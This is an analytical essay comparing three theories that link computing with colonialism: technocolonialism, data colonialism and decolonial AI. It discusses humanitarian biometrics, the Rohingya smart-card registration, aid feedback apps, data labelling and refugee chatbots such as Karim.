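# Mirca Madianou's technocolonialism compared with data colonialism and decolonial AI

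## The three concepts and the theory they share

Technocolonialism is a concept from media studies about the effects of digital technology in humanitarian aid. Mirca Madianou, a professor at Goldsmiths, University of London, introduced it in print in 2019. Aid agencies present fingerprint databases, feedback apps and artificial intelligence as help for people in crisis, but Madianou argues that these tools also renew relations of dependency dating from colonial rule. Two related concepts come from the same years. Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego use the term data colonialism for the turning of human life into data for profit, which they regard as a new stage of colonialism. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac proposed decolonial AI, a programme for using the study of colonialism to foresee harms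 from AI and change how people build it.

The three concepts were developed to explain different things to different audiences. They are easy to confuse because they appeared within about two years of one another, all connect computing with empire, and all draw on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano.

### Colonialism, coloniality and imperial ruins

Colonialism ordinarily means rule over territory. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) characterise it as the appropriation of land, the exploitation of nature and human labour, and direct control of social structures. By that definition, it largely ended when the colonies won independence. Decolonial theorists argue that much of what colonial rule set up outlasted it, and they call what survived coloniality.

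The sociologist Aníbal Quijano wrote about coloniality from 1989 and gave the idea its best-known form, the "coloniality of power". Colonial rule had codified racial discrimination and placed European knowledge above every other kind, and both became interwoven with global capitalism. These hierarchies remained after independence. Quijano located them in four areas of life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge together with people's sense of themselves. In *Decolonial Media Studies*, Crofts Wiley describes coloniality more generally as the continuing force of forms of power and knowledge that Europeans began imposing about 500 years ago.

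This distinction lets theorists call software colonial even when no empire is behind it, but it also greatly broadens the word's meaning. Mohamed and colleagues concede that careless use of the theory reduces people's lives to crude pairs such as "North and South", and they warn against grand narratives of injustice and against speaking for the oppressed.

Madianou also draws on the anthropologist and historian Ann Laura Stoler, who argues that empires leave behind durable "ruins". Some are physical and others intangible, such as discrimination. People can reactivate and rework them under new conditions, often without knowing it, because the link with the colonial past is "occluded", or hidden, so observers mistake the result for something new. Stoler uses the term "imperial formations" for processes that are still unfolding, to distinguish them from an empire with a recognisable sovereign.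 One of her cases is refugee camps, which she sees as continuous with nineteenth-century penal colonies, where the authorities both abandoned inmates and watched them closely.

Occlusion makes the idea hard to test, because a hidden link can look the same as a missing one. The idea is most convincing where someone can document the historical link, as with biometrics, the identification of people by bodily measurements such as fingerprints or iris scans. Bot Populi's *Reading Technocolonialism Infrastructures of Caring from a Distance*, a review of Madianou's book, describes how she traces the technology to race science and empire. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, first used biometrics to catch Afghan refugees who claimed aid more than once. Officials in colonial India had tested fingerprinting for a similar purpose, to combat pension fraud.

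### Data colonialism: a theory of a new economic order

Jim Thatcher, David O'Sullivan and Dillon Mahmoudi proposed the phrase "data colonialism" in a geography journal in 2016, before Couldry and Mejias developed their thesis. They started from David Harvey's "accumulation by dispossession", the idea that capitalism expands by taking things from the people who hold them, and offered the colonial comparison as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias (2021) point out in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* that the explanation therefore rests on capitalism.

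Couldry and Mejias claim that data colonialism is real colonialism, not just a metaphor. Their article appeared online in *Television & New Media* in 2018, and their book, *The Costs of Connection*, followed in 2019. In the book, they define data colonialism as the appropriation of human life through data extraction, whereas the older colonialism appropriated territory. The book argues that this new colonialism is under way and is building a social and economic order on which capitalism can draw. In 2024, they still held this view, telling the LSE Review of Books that data colonialism was "an emerging social order" in which elites try to seize the world's resources.

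In Couldry and Mejias's account, a company that converts people's friendships into data to make money from them has appropriated part of their lives. They prefer "data colonialism" to the looser "digital colonialism" because digitisation alone, such as a parish scanning its old registers, does not meet their definition. Since any human life can yield data, the theory covers both rich and poor countries. They identify two centres of power, China and the West, and expect the worst consequences where the new extraction overlaps with the legacy of the old.

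Much of the intellectual background is economic history. Marx had treated colonial plunder as "primitive accumulation", an early stage that industrial capitalism left behind. Couldry and Mejias side with critics of that view such as Eric Williams and Cedric Robinson, and with Sven Beckert, a historian of cotton, who places slavery and forced labour at the core of capitalism's growth. They draw on Quijano chiefly for his point that colonisers presented one people's outlook as universal reason. Couldry and Mejias see the same presumption in the promise that collecting enough data will let experts understand and govern the world.

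### Technocolonialism: an account of one sector

Madianou first presented the concept in a keynote talk at Columbia University in April 2018 and published it as an article in the journal *Social Media + Society* in July 2019. The article defines technocolonialism as the convergence of digital developments with humanitarian structures and market forces, and the way this convergence renews and reshapes colonial relations of dependency. A biometric scanner is therefore not technocolonial by itself. Madianou holds that neither technology nor free-market policy can explain why digital projects are set up in refugee camps in particular without the history that produced the camps and the aid system.

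Madianou identifies several ways colonial relations return. Organisations extract value from refugees' data and from testing new technology on refugees. Data systems make previously intangible discrimination tangible and help produce social orders that entrench the coloniality of power. The language of emergency is used to justify practices that might otherwise meet resistance.

Madianou relies on Stoler's idea of ruins most in her claim about discrimination, as the registration of Rohingya refugees illustrates. After almost a million Rohingya fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh, the Bangladeshi government and UNHCR registered them biometrically, through a private contractor. The system offered the label "Myanmar nationals", which Myanmar itself rejects for them, and did not include "Rohingya" as an ethnic identity. Myanmar's 2014 census had also left out "Rohingya" and labelled them "Bengali".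 The new database thus repeated an earlier refusal to recognise the Rohingya, but made it look like a neutral fact and harder to contest. Madianou concludes that data practices help to constitute a humanitarian crisis, because what these records say can affect whether a refugee finds work, receives health care or faces return.

Technocolonialism, unlike the other two concepts, came out of fieldwork. For the 2019 article, Madianou drew on 37 interviews with seven groups, including donors, aid workers, entrepreneurs, software developers and affected people. She also observed hackathons, short contests in which programmers devise solutions to a set problem, and followed the sector's debates online between 2016 and 2019. She used cases from the study to illustrate the concept, not to report the study in full, and acknowledged that not every innovation in aid is problematic. The article can therefore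 show how the process works in particular places, but not how common it is.

York (2026), in *Mirca Madianou, Technocolonialism*, traces the book back to 2013, when Madianou began a year of ethnographic research in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan. Madianou (2024), in *Technocolonialism*, draws on eight years of work on digital technology in humanitarian operations and slightly changes the definition she gave in the article. She adds state power to humanitarian structures and market forces, and the convergence now renews "colonial legacies" instead of relations of dependency. Adding state power brings the definition into line with her evidence, since governments and their borders already had a large part in the article. York describes the concept as a meeting of digital innovation, humanitarianism and coloniality. This summary is useful, but it omits companies and states. It also treats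 coloniality as one of the things that converge, whereas Madianou defines technocolonialism as a convergence that renews colonial legacies.

According to Bot Populi, the book's introduction also places Madianou among decolonial, postcolonial and Black radical thinkers and scholars of infrastructure. The interest in infrastructure shapes the conclusion, which describes technocolonialism as "infrastructural violence", according to a chapter summary on the site Co-liberative Computing. The phrase refers to quiet, indirect harm from systems that link governments, companies and aid organisations so closely that it is hard to tell who is accountable.

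### Decolonial AI: a method of foresight

Mohamed, Png and Isaac published their paper in *Philosophy and Technology* in 2020. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Png was at the University of Oxford. They wrote in a personal capacity for colleagues who design, train and deploy AI systems and who, in their view, lacked a way to foresee certain harms.

Mohamed and colleagues use "foresight" to mean the effort to anticipate how today's choices will shape the future, and they propose to base it on hindsight about colonialism. One of their opening examples of a failure of foresight is an algorithm widely used in American health care to select patients for a programme of extra support. It relied on the past cost of each patient's care, and it rejected African-American patients at a higher rate than white ones. The buyers had wanted to hold down costs, and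 using cost as the measure carried an existing inequality into the selection. Developers might have caught the problem if they had asked beforehand whose values the measure served and who would lose out.

They use the term algorithmic coloniality for colonial patterns of power that operate in algorithms and in the institutions around them. These patterns affect how societies allocate resources, how people behave and whom existing systems discriminate against. The term covers three categories.

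- Algorithmic oppression: automated systems extend the subordination of one social group and the privilege of another, as when facial recognition fails to detect Black faces.
- Algorithmic exploitation: the industries around AI take unfair advantage of people, often already marginalised, for example as badly paid labellers of data or as test subjects for unfinished software.
- Algorithmic dispossession: policies concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority, as when a few rich countries write the rules for AI that everyone else must live with.

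They suggest "tactics" and don't claim to offer a complete solution. They ask AI researchers to adopt what the computer scientist Philip Agre called a critical technical practice, which combines building systems with questioning the assumptions behind them. They want the centres of power to learn from the margins, reversing the usual direction of teaching. They also call for political communities strong enough to contest a system or have it withdrawn. Couldry and Mejias describe the programme as a reform of fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. This description is somewhat too narrow, because much of the paper concerns labour, international policy and development aid, but they are right that it offers no theory of the data economy as a whole.

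Mohamed and colleagues also draw on Quijano, but for a different purpose. Madianou uses the coloniality of power to describe the standing of refugees in relation to the agencies that register them, whereas Mohamed and colleagues use it to form questions for a design team, such as whom a mainstream definition of fairness protects and whom it leaves out. They also adopt Harvey's idea of dispossession, by way of Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi. They cite Stoler only in their warning about crude pairs and do not use the theory of imperial ruins.

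### Who cites whom

Most citations among the founding texts are to work on data colonialism, which came first. Madianou's 2019 article cites Thatcher and his co-authors as well as Couldry and Mejias, but she writes that some of these arguments give too little attention to the inequality between the Global North (the richer, mostly former colonising countries) and the Global South (the poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones). Mohamed and colleagues cite the same authors, including both the article and the book by Couldry and Mejias, and say that algorithmic coloniality builds on data colonialism.

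There is no such link between Madianou and the decolonial AI paper. Her article appeared six months before the paper was submitted, so it could not have cited the paper, and the paper does not list her in its references. The paper comes closest to her subject in a passage on AI for good, the label for projects that present AI as a remedy for social problems, where it mentions "surveillance humanitarianism" and credits the phrase to Mark Latonero.

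Couldry and Mejias set the three concepts side by side in their 2021 survey. They treat both Madianou and Mohamed's group as part of a "decolonial turn" in research on data, and they separate technocolonialism from their own thesis by what each says about causes. For Madianou, as they read her, data practices take a specific form in places where colonial history has left distinctive kinds of social and economic power. Their own claim is more ambitious: extracting data is a new kind of appropriation that opens a new phase of colonialism, wherever it happens. Bot Populi makes a similar distinction between a theory that begins with a break from historical colonialism and one that begins with its persistence. The contrast is slightly overstated, because Couldry and Mejias also insist on five centuries of continuity, but their thesis, unlike Madianou's, depends on something new having begun.

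## What is extracted, from whom and for whose benefit

Madianou, Couldry and Mejias, and Mohamed and colleagues all write about extraction, by which they mean taking value from people's data, labour or participation for someone else's benefit. They disagree about what that value is. Couldry and Mejias see it as a raw material for business. For Madianou it is often evidence an aid agency can show its donors, and for Mohamed and colleagues it includes badly paid work.

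### The argument for a new stage of colonialism

The data colonialism argument starts from the historical claim that industrial capitalism grew out of colonialism's management methods as well as its profits. Couldry and Mejias cite Sven Beckert's judgement that the all-encompassing control of workers, a core feature of capitalism, had its first great success on the cotton plantations of the American South. They reason that if colonialism once made a new kind of capitalism possible, another round of appropriation could do the same.

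Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, call the industry that makes money today by recording people's lives the "social quantification sector". It includes makers of devices such as Apple, platforms such as Facebook and Alibaba, data brokers such as Acxiom, and the many ordinary firms that collect data on their own operations. People become available to this industry through "data relations", the dealings with institutions that make their lives recordable. Couldry and Mejias expect these relations to become as routine as wage labour. They reject the popular comparison of data with oil because data about a life, unlike oil, doesn't exist until someone has arranged that life so as to record it. The only precedent they see for such an increase in what capital can exploit is the colonial expansion that began in the late fifteenth century.

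Couldry and Mejias find the same presumption of superior reason in colonial rule and Big Data, and in both it justifies extraction. Companies also treat data as "just there" for the taking. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, whom Couldry and Mejias cite, compares this attitude with *terra nullius*, the doctrine that let colonisers treat inhabited land as if it belonged to nobody.

From these premises, Couldry and Mejias conclude that a new stage of colonialism has begun. The conclusion follows only if colonialism is defined by its function, as they define it, as the dispossession of resources and the normalisation of that dispossession to fuel capitalism's growth. Someone who defines colonialism by conquest and foreign rule could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion. The premise about scale is also partly a forecast. Couldry and Mejias write that the long-term consequences "may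 be" as far-reaching as those of the earlier appropriation, and call the capitalism that will follow "still undefined".

In Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism, almost anyone can lose out, including people who never consented. A company can identify the person behind anonymous records by combining them with a little other information, so individual consent is a weak protection. Couldry and Mejias therefore think that deleting an app achieves little and that only a response from society as a whole could work.

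### The objection from violence

Segura and Waisbord (2019), two scholars of Latin American media, reject the word "colonialism" for these practices in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*. They argue that colonialism requires taking over lands and populations by physical force, and that platforms have no army behind them. They object in particular to Couldry and Mejias's comparison of a platform's terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, the declaration in which Spanish conquerors demanded that Indigenous people submit to Crown and Church. People who refuse a company's terms lose a service rather than facing war and enslavement, as people who refused the conquerors did. Segura and Waisbord agree that data capitalism turns people into resources, but they would call this "data extractivism" or "data exploitation".

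Segura and Waisbord also doubt that this appropriation of data reaches everyone. In 2015, 54.4 per cent of Latin Americans used the internet, and the growth in access had gone mainly to better-off groups. Segura and Waisbord argue that companies or states determined to turn every life into data would have connected more people, so companies evidently pick some populations and ignore others. Latin American states also had not built the information systems that surveillance in the North relies on. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism may spread unevenly, but they answer that China achieved intense datafication in less than half a century and that American companies are extending connections, and their own portals, in many countries. The 2015 figures are too old to settle who is right.

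Couldry and Mejias write that data colonialism needs less physical force than earlier colonialism because it builds on more than two centuries of capitalist social relations, but they argue that it is still colonialism. Earlier colonisers also turned to other means, including law and "scientific" data collection, as their relations with the colonised developed. For Couldry and Mejias, the core of colonialism is a few people's claim to be entitled to the world's resources, not any particular method. They told the LSE Review of Books that the methods of colonialism had always varied while its function, "to extract, to dispossess", stayed the same.

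They also limit the comparison. In a talk, Couldry and Mejias (2019) said that data colonialism does not match the violence of historical colonialism. At a conference panel with Madianou, published as Brevini, Jensen and colleagues (2021), *Analyzing the Platform Economy*, they called their comparison "strictly limited and strategic". It covers the scale and depth of appropriation at the start of colonialism, and leaves out the imperial administrations and racial hierarchies that developed over the following centuries.

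This limit weakens Couldry and Mejias's reply to Segura and Waisbord. Colonialism began with conquest, and the shift from force towards law and science came in the later period that they set aside. They can still argue that capitalism has made force less necessary, but that explains why data colonialism differs from historical colonialism without making the two more alike. *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* (2020) similarly argues that the theory relies on an essentialist idea of colonialism that neglects its material history. The term "data extractivism" would describe nearly everything that Couldry and Mejias observe companies doing. It would drop their claim that a new historical stage has begun, which is the hardest part of the theory to check so early.

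### The feedback app in Cox's Bazar

Madianou's main example of extraction is about an app for collecting feedback. A large intergovernmental agency, which she does not name, developed the app and used it with Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. The example involves no sale of data.

1. Refugees use a smartphone to submit a comment or a short video about the aid they receive, and the app uploads it to a server.
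2. The agency gathers the submissions into a database and maps, which its staff use to manage the project.
3. The agency presents the results to donors and government partners as evidence of the project's impact.
4. The evidence helps to justify further funding, for which agencies compete in short cycles.

The app's website listed its objectives as tracking outputs, monitoring a project's progress and sharing its outcomes with colleagues, governments, donors and others. It did not list accountability to refugees, although that was the app's apparent purpose. Madianou calls data "a new currency" in aid. Donors fund assistance to refugees, and refugees' comments are passed back to donors as proof that it was worth paying for. The agency gains legitimacy and grants. Companies that work with agencies can gain publicity, new markets, access to data and the chance to pilot products.

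People inside the sector gave Madianou some support for this reading. One described feedback tools as "sucking apps" that take from communities and give nothing back. Others said they had wanted to make their agency more visible or prove a point within their own organisation. An officer involved in another app spoke of wanting to "gamify our relationship with migrants", meaning to add elements of play. Madianou expects this would lead refugees to supply more data.

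Reporting people's comments to donors is not necessarily exploitative, and Madianou says it would not be a problem if agencies acted on them. Her claim that they often don't is based partly on earlier research. In *The Appearance of Accountability*, Madianou, Ong and colleagues (2016) drew on the year of fieldwork after Typhoon Haiyan and on 139 interviews with aid workers and affected people. They found that digitised feedback went to donors as evidence of impact and did not return to the communities that had supplied it. Madianou's book also discusses this material. Co-liberative Computing mentions a woman called Dolores among those who asked for help, did not qualify, and received either no reply or an automated one.

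Agencies give a more favourable account. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a United Nations agency, reported that 88 per cent of its missions and projects said in a survey that they use feedback to adjust their work or improve later projects. Missions have an obvious reason to answer yes, and the figure does not show what they changed. IOM presents *Community Response Map* as a means of two-way communication and advertises *Community Response App* as a way to "demonstrate the impact of projects to key stakeholders". An agency can use the same comments for both purposes. For Cox's Bazar, the best test would be a record of what refugees asked for and what the agency then did. Madianou has only indirect evidence of this, including an interviewee from the Rohingya response who said that efforts to communicate with communities "came after key decisions had been taken".

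Her study was better suited to explaining why agencies build such apps than to finding out how refugees experience them. She conducted the 37 interviews between July 2016 and May 2019, mainly in London, New York, Athens and Washington, with several by video call to people in overseas missions. She interviewed some affected people but does not say how many, and her discussion of the app quotes people who work in aid but no refugees. She also does not trace any donor's funding decision back to a set of comments, so the link to funding is an inference from the app's stated objectives and the incentives that agencies face. The Haiyan research provides more evidence about affected people, though in another country and after a different kind of disaster.

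"Extraction" may also be too mild a word for some of what happens. Bot Populi quotes Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, who studies humanitarian technology, speaking at a seminar on Madianou's book. People who take gold from a mine and leave make the village poorer, Jacobsen said, but the villagers "are not newly insecure". Collecting data, by contrast, can create a new danger. This matters more for biometric registration than for a comment about food rations, because people cannot replace their fingerprints if a hostile government obtains them.

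### Data labelling

Much of the extraction described in the decolonial AI paper takes place through paid work. Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, for instance by marking what a photograph contains. Mohamed and colleagues adopt the term "ghost workers" for the labellers, who work through online platforms or for specialised companies, for very low pay and with little protection. In extreme cases, companies have used prisoners or economically vulnerable people in places with limited labour laws. Mohamed and colleagues describe labelling as the extraction of knowledge as well as labour, because the labellers supply the common sense that makes the data useful.

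They acknowledge that the work also brings economic development, flexible hours and new forms of rehabilitation, so their complaint is about the terms of the exchange. A labeller may be better off with the job and still receive an unfairly small share of what the work is worth. Refugees who comment through an app receive no wage, so in their case the question is whether the agency gives them anything in return.

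Mohamed and colleagues trace the link with colonialism through labour law. Colonial history affects how countries regulate work today, and companies that can move tasks across borders profit from the resulting differences. As partial evidence, they note that many labellers live in former colonies. This fits their account, but companies looking only for low wages and English speakers would choose many of the same places, although English is often a colonial inheritance there. Mohamed and colleagues rely on other people's research here and give no pay rates, so they identify a likely injustice but don't show how large it is.

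### How much each theory attributes to data

Couldry and Mejias rank theories of this kind by how much causal weight each gives to data. The lowest is "digital colonialism" as used by Michael Kwet, who studies American technology companies in southern Africa. On their reading of Kwet, data businesses behave like other capitalist businesses and profit from inherited advantages, such as Facebook's in Africa. Technocolonialism comes next because it ties the form of data practices to places with a colonial past. They put their own thesis, data colonialism, at the top as "the most ambitious". Decolonial AI does not appear in the ranking.

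The order reflects the size of each theory's claim, and a larger claim needs more evidence, but the order may understate Madianou's position. At the panel that Brevini and colleagues record, she separated technocolonialism from neocolonialism because technologies "aren't just tools" but the means through which colonial legacies are realised now. She gives data a strong causal role but in a narrower setting, and that narrowness later became a point of dispute over the Global North.

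| | Data colonialism | Technocolonialism | Decolonial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is taken | Human life in the form of data | Data and participation | Labour and knowledge, in the case of labelling |
| From whom | Potentially anyone | Refugees and others who depend on aid | Labellers, many of them in former colonies |
| Who gains | Companies and states | Aid agencies, donors and companies | The AI industry |
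| Form of the gain | Profit and the power to govern | Legitimacy, grants, publicity and new business | Cheap training data |

### Free Basics and CloudWalk

The theories differ on two cases that don't involve an aid agency. In the first, Facebook's Free Basics programme offered poor people in developing countries "free" internet access, limited to a stripped-down version of Facebook and a few preselected apps. Facebook gained users and access to their data.

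The exchange of a service for data fits data colonialism well, but Couldry and Mejias cite Free Basics for a more modest claim, that a neo-colonial legacy still shapes how capitalism develops. The modest claim is sensible because Facebook also collected data from users in rich countries, and the legacy helps explain why it could offer poorer countries such a limited internet. The programme also complicates Segura and Waisbord's point about selective interest, because Facebook wanted poor users but was willing to give them an inferior product.

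Madianou calls Free Basics exploitative and colonial in attitude, but discusses it alongside what others call digital colonialism. Her 2019 definition of technocolonialism requires humanitarian structures, and Free Basics had none. By the time of the panel recorded by Brevini and colleagues, she had extended the framework to "tech-for-good" projects, in which technology companies offer solutions to social problems. Free Basics fits this wider definition, but so would almost any product that a company markets as a social benefit. Decolonial AI is more helpful here on design than on extraction. Mohamed and colleagues recommend developing systems with the communities that will use them, which for Free Basics would have meant asking users which services they wanted.

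The second case involves CloudWalk, a Chinese AI company commissioned to collect biometric data from Zimbabwe's citizens for a national identity programme. Madianou, citing a Quartz news report, writes that CloudWalk openly admits reusing the data to improve facial recognition software it sells worldwide. She does not say how many faces it reused or how much the software improved.

Data colonialism accounts most easily for the Zimbabwean case, in which citizens' faces become an input to a Chinese company's product. China is one of the two centres of power that Couldry and Mejias identify. Citizens are also less free to refuse a national identity scheme than an app, which brings the case somewhat closer to the coercion that Segura and Waisbord find missing, though it is still far from conquest. Technocolonialism fits less well because, as Madianou notes, no humanitarian organisation took part.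 She uses the case to warn about collecting data where legal safeguards are weak. Zimbabwe was colonised by Britain, not China, so any colonial link would have to come from those weak safeguards and the country's dependence on foreign technology.

In their work on decolonial AI, Mohamed and colleagues count facial recognition's failure to detect Black faces as algorithmic oppression. A company can correct that failure by training its software on images of African faces, but if it takes the images without permission or payment, it replaces oppression with exploitation. An accuracy test would show only the improvement, so to find the exploitation, a developer would also have to ask who supplied the images and on what terms.

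## Experiments on vulnerable people and the role of aid organisations

Companies and agencies can also benefit by testing unfinished technology on people. Madianou counts this as a kind of extraction, but it raises a separate problem, because a test can harm people even if nobody keeps their data.

### Karim, the therapy chatbot

In March 2016, the Silicon Valley start-up X2AI launched a psychotherapy chatbot called Karim for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The country had more than a million Syrian refugees and too few trained therapists. Karim simulated conversation in Arabic by text message or Facebook Messenger. X2AI's partners were Field Innovation Team, a non-profit that works on technology for disasters, and Singularity University, a business incubator. Madianou (2021) writes in *Nonhuman humanitarianism* that they reportedly piloted Karim on 60 Syrians, "mostly men and boys".

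Karim was a pared-down version of Tess, X2AI's chatbot for people with depression and anxiety. Tess supplements a therapist's work, but X2AI released Karim without making therapists available. Madianou asks why American users need a therapist's support and refugees do not, when the trauma of war may make refugees' problems more acute. She adds that therapy depends on knowing how people in a particular culture express emotions such as shame, and a translated script does not provide that knowledge.

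X2AI could reply that many refugees would otherwise have had no therapy. That is a fair argument for offering something, but it doesn't justify leaving out clinicians during a trial, when the designers know least about what can go wrong. Supervising 60 people also takes far fewer clinicians than treating a million.

Madianou thinks a pilot like this can help a company improve its product and attract attention. Karim brought X2AI coverage in the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian* and elsewhere, which Madianou suggests the company's other products might not have received. One of her interviewees said that companies bring products to the humanitarian sector before they have found a market for them, and called the resulting headlines "essentially advertising for companies".

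Madianou's evidence that X2AI gained publicity from the pilot is stronger than her evidence that it improved its product. She cites the press articles, but she does not show what X2AI changed after the pilot or whether the coverage brought in customers. She also gives no results for the 60 Syrians, so the case shows a double standard in care but does not show that the pilot harmed them.

Madianou explains the publicity with the anthropologist Alfred Gell's idea of the "enchantment of technology". Gell argued that people are most impressed by an object when they cannot see the work behind it, and that its owner gains status as a result. His example was the carved prow boards of Trobriand canoes, which dazzled trading partners into offering more valuable goods. Madianou applies the idea to Refugee Text, a chatbot for refugees arriving in Europe that the Design Museum in London exhibited, although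 very few people seem to have used it.

Her book extends the idea of experimentation beyond pilots. In *Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies*, the humanitarian scholar Larissa Fast (2026) explains Madianou's term "surreptitious experimentation": digital systems run continuously in the background of aid work, nobody asks for consent, and the systems make possible further experiments that nobody has yet defined. Karim's designers had a product to test and a known group of users, whereas an agency with a fingerprint database can try out a new use years later on everyone it has enrolled.

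The concept explains why consent given once may not cover what happens afterwards. It also stretches the word "experiment", which could then apply to almost any system that its owners keep changing. It is most convincing when someone can identify a new use and show that people did not agree to it.

### What a better chatbot would change

For her research on chatbots, Madianou conducted 45 interviews between July 2016 and June 2020. The seven groups of interviewees she lists do not include refugees. In 2020 she also tried CHITCHAT ten times. The World Food Programme (WFP) had tested this chatbot in Kakuma and Kalobeyei, two neighbouring refugee settlements in Kenya. During the longest exchange, CHITCHAT gave the amount of cash aid for one person in Kakuma but could not explain why people in Kalobeyei received a different amount. It also gave 27 May as the date of the next monthly payment,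 although the exchange took place in December.

Chatbots built on large language models generate their own text instead of choosing from prepared answers, and they can handle follow-up questions of this kind. Eckard and Schertzer (2026), in *Humanitarians, beware the lure of artificial intelligence*, describe how general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini have entered aid work. Many non-governmental organisations now have policies on how their staff may use them, and some organisations use AI-generated pictures to avoid problems with image rights. Funding cuts have made the promised savings more attractive. Staff are the main users of these tools, whereas Karim and CHITCHAT dealt with refugees directly. Eckard and Schertzer do not name a newer chatbot that does so. They also give little idea of how common each use is, because they argue against adoption rather than survey it.

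A capable model would remove Madianou's objection that humanitarian chatbots cannot hold a conversation. WFP ran CHITCHAT in English, which excluded older refugees, so a model that worked well in Dinka, Somali and Kiswahili would also weaken her objection about language. But however fluent the model is, it will still give the wrong payment date if it works from an old timetable, and a refugee may spend hours and money travelling to the wrong place.

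Her other objections mostly concern the organisations that run the chatbot. Someone still has to answer for bad advice, step in when a patient is in danger and act on complaints. Eckard and Schertzer add that an organisation loses control of any data its staff enter into a commercial chatbot. Phone ownership also limits access, as fewer than 20 per cent of households in Kalobeyei had a phone when WFP ran its pilot. A convincing chatbot could even give an agency more reason to cut the staff who would notice its mistakes.

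Even so, the argument for a service like Karim is stronger now than in 2016, because it could give much better help. Whether it still needs a therapist on call depends on how often users come to harm without one, and Madianou's study was not designed to measure that.

### Beta-testing and ethics dumping

Mohamed and colleagues discuss experimentation in terms of beta-testing, the routine practice of trying an early version of software on real users to find its faults. They argue that it becomes exploitative when an organisation tests in another country because that country lacks safeguards or because the test would be illegal at home, a practice called ethics dumping. They also describe "ethics shirking", in which an organisation does no more to protect people from harm than the law requires.

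Mohamed and colleagues' main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy based in Britain. They write that it developed and tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Nigeria's election came before the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election of 2016, but Kenya's, in August 2017, came after both and so cannot have been a test for either. Weak laws could still have made Kenya attractive to the company, and the harm to Kenyan voters does not depend on whether the tools were later used elsewhere. Mohamed and colleagues also ask why the company's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies.

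Mohamed and colleagues include some cases from within rich countries. New Zealand's government first aimed its predictive tools for child welfare at Māori families, and the data company Palantir tried out predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. The people who bore the risk shared a nationality with the majority but differed in race and history. Mohamed and colleagues therefore cover a wider range of cases than Madianou, who concentrates on technology designed in the Global North and tried out in the Global South.

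Ethics dumping is also easier to check, because an investigator can compare the rules in the two places. Madianou shows that X2AI gave refugees less support than its American users, but she doesn't show that American law would have barred the same pilot. One aid worker she interviewed did accuse the aid sector in general of doing things in Africa that would lead to arrests in Europe.

Couldry and Mejias's definition of data colonialism does not treat experimentation separately. A trial matters under it if the trial produces data or draws people into relations that will produce it. Their theory could therefore explain why a company would want records of refugees' conversations with the chatbot Karim. It is less useful for explaining what happens when a patient receives bad advice from a chatbot that stores nothing.

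### Why aid agencies adopt the technology

Madianou explains the sector's enthusiasm for digital tools by the kinds of reasoning that drive its decisions, which she calls logics. She named five in 2019.

- Accountability: agencies expect interactive technology to let people judge the aid they receive.
- Audit: donors demand figures that prove a project's impact and efficiency.
- Capitalism: companies seek publicity, markets and data, and they recast political problems as problems for business to solve.
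- Solutionism: engineers and volunteers look for technical answers to complex social problems. At a hackathon held in the Vatican in 2018, only one of the ten judging criteria concerned the problem of displacement itself.
- Securitisation: governments treat refugees as a security threat and use technology to monitor them.

The book adds a sixth logic, resistance, which works against the other five. *Contesting Technocolonialism* (Madianou, 2022) had already collected examples of resistance from the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan. Many people ignored the agencies' digital platforms, and some used a humanitarian radio and messaging service to dedicate songs to one another. Fast recounts an example from the book in which two people called Dina and Carol bombarded community leaders with text messages to protest that they had been left off aid lists. Madianou cautions that such acts do not amount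 to decolonisation, which would require a radical redistribution of power.

Several of these logics usually operate at once, and Madianou treats the divisions between them as analytical. The divisions help describe an agency's mixed motives, but they do not predict which motive will prevail when two conflict. To see which motive prevailed in a particular case, one has to look at what the agency and the government did.

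### The registration of the Rohingya

Madianou sees four of her original logics, all except solutionism, behind the biometric registration of refugees. In Bangladesh, a private contractor carried out the registration, UNHCR wanted to deliver aid without fraud, and a government minister said openly that the purpose was to keep a record of people who should go home.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) gives the fullest account of what happened. Bangladesh collected biometrics from Rohingya refugees in 2017. UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with the government in January 2018, and they began a joint registration that June, which included fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family's place of origin. Refugees over the age of 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other essential services.

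The card also omitted "Rohingya" as an ethnic category and called its holder a "Forcibly Displaced Myanmar National". UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had pressed for this wording and for a written commitment on the card against forced return. The wording denied the refugees their own name, but it also affirmed a connection with Myanmar that Myanmar's government disputes. Madianou's description of the category as an erasure covers only the first effect.

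In November 2018, Rohingya refugees went on strike against the cards. They feared that Bangladesh would share their data with Myanmar, objected that the cards omitted their ethnic name, and complained that nobody had consulted them. Madianou writes that police responded to the strike with violence and that registration continued the next day.

Aid still depends on enrolment. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reported that between 300 and 400 families in two camps had lost food aid, cooking fuel and access to clinics after refusing to give biometric data. Many had lived there since the early 1990s. Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list* reported UNHCR's reply that registration remained open to them and that, with funding shrinking, the agency had to make sure nobody diverted aid. This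 reasoning follows the logic of audit. Preventing diversion is a legitimate aim, but a family that must enrol to get food has not freely consented.

### Who gave the data to Myanmar

UNHCR shared refugees' data with Bangladesh, and Bangladesh passed data to Myanmar. According to Human Rights Watch, Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, with biometric and other details, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but acknowledged that the data in lists from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration, in non-digital form such as images of thumbprints.

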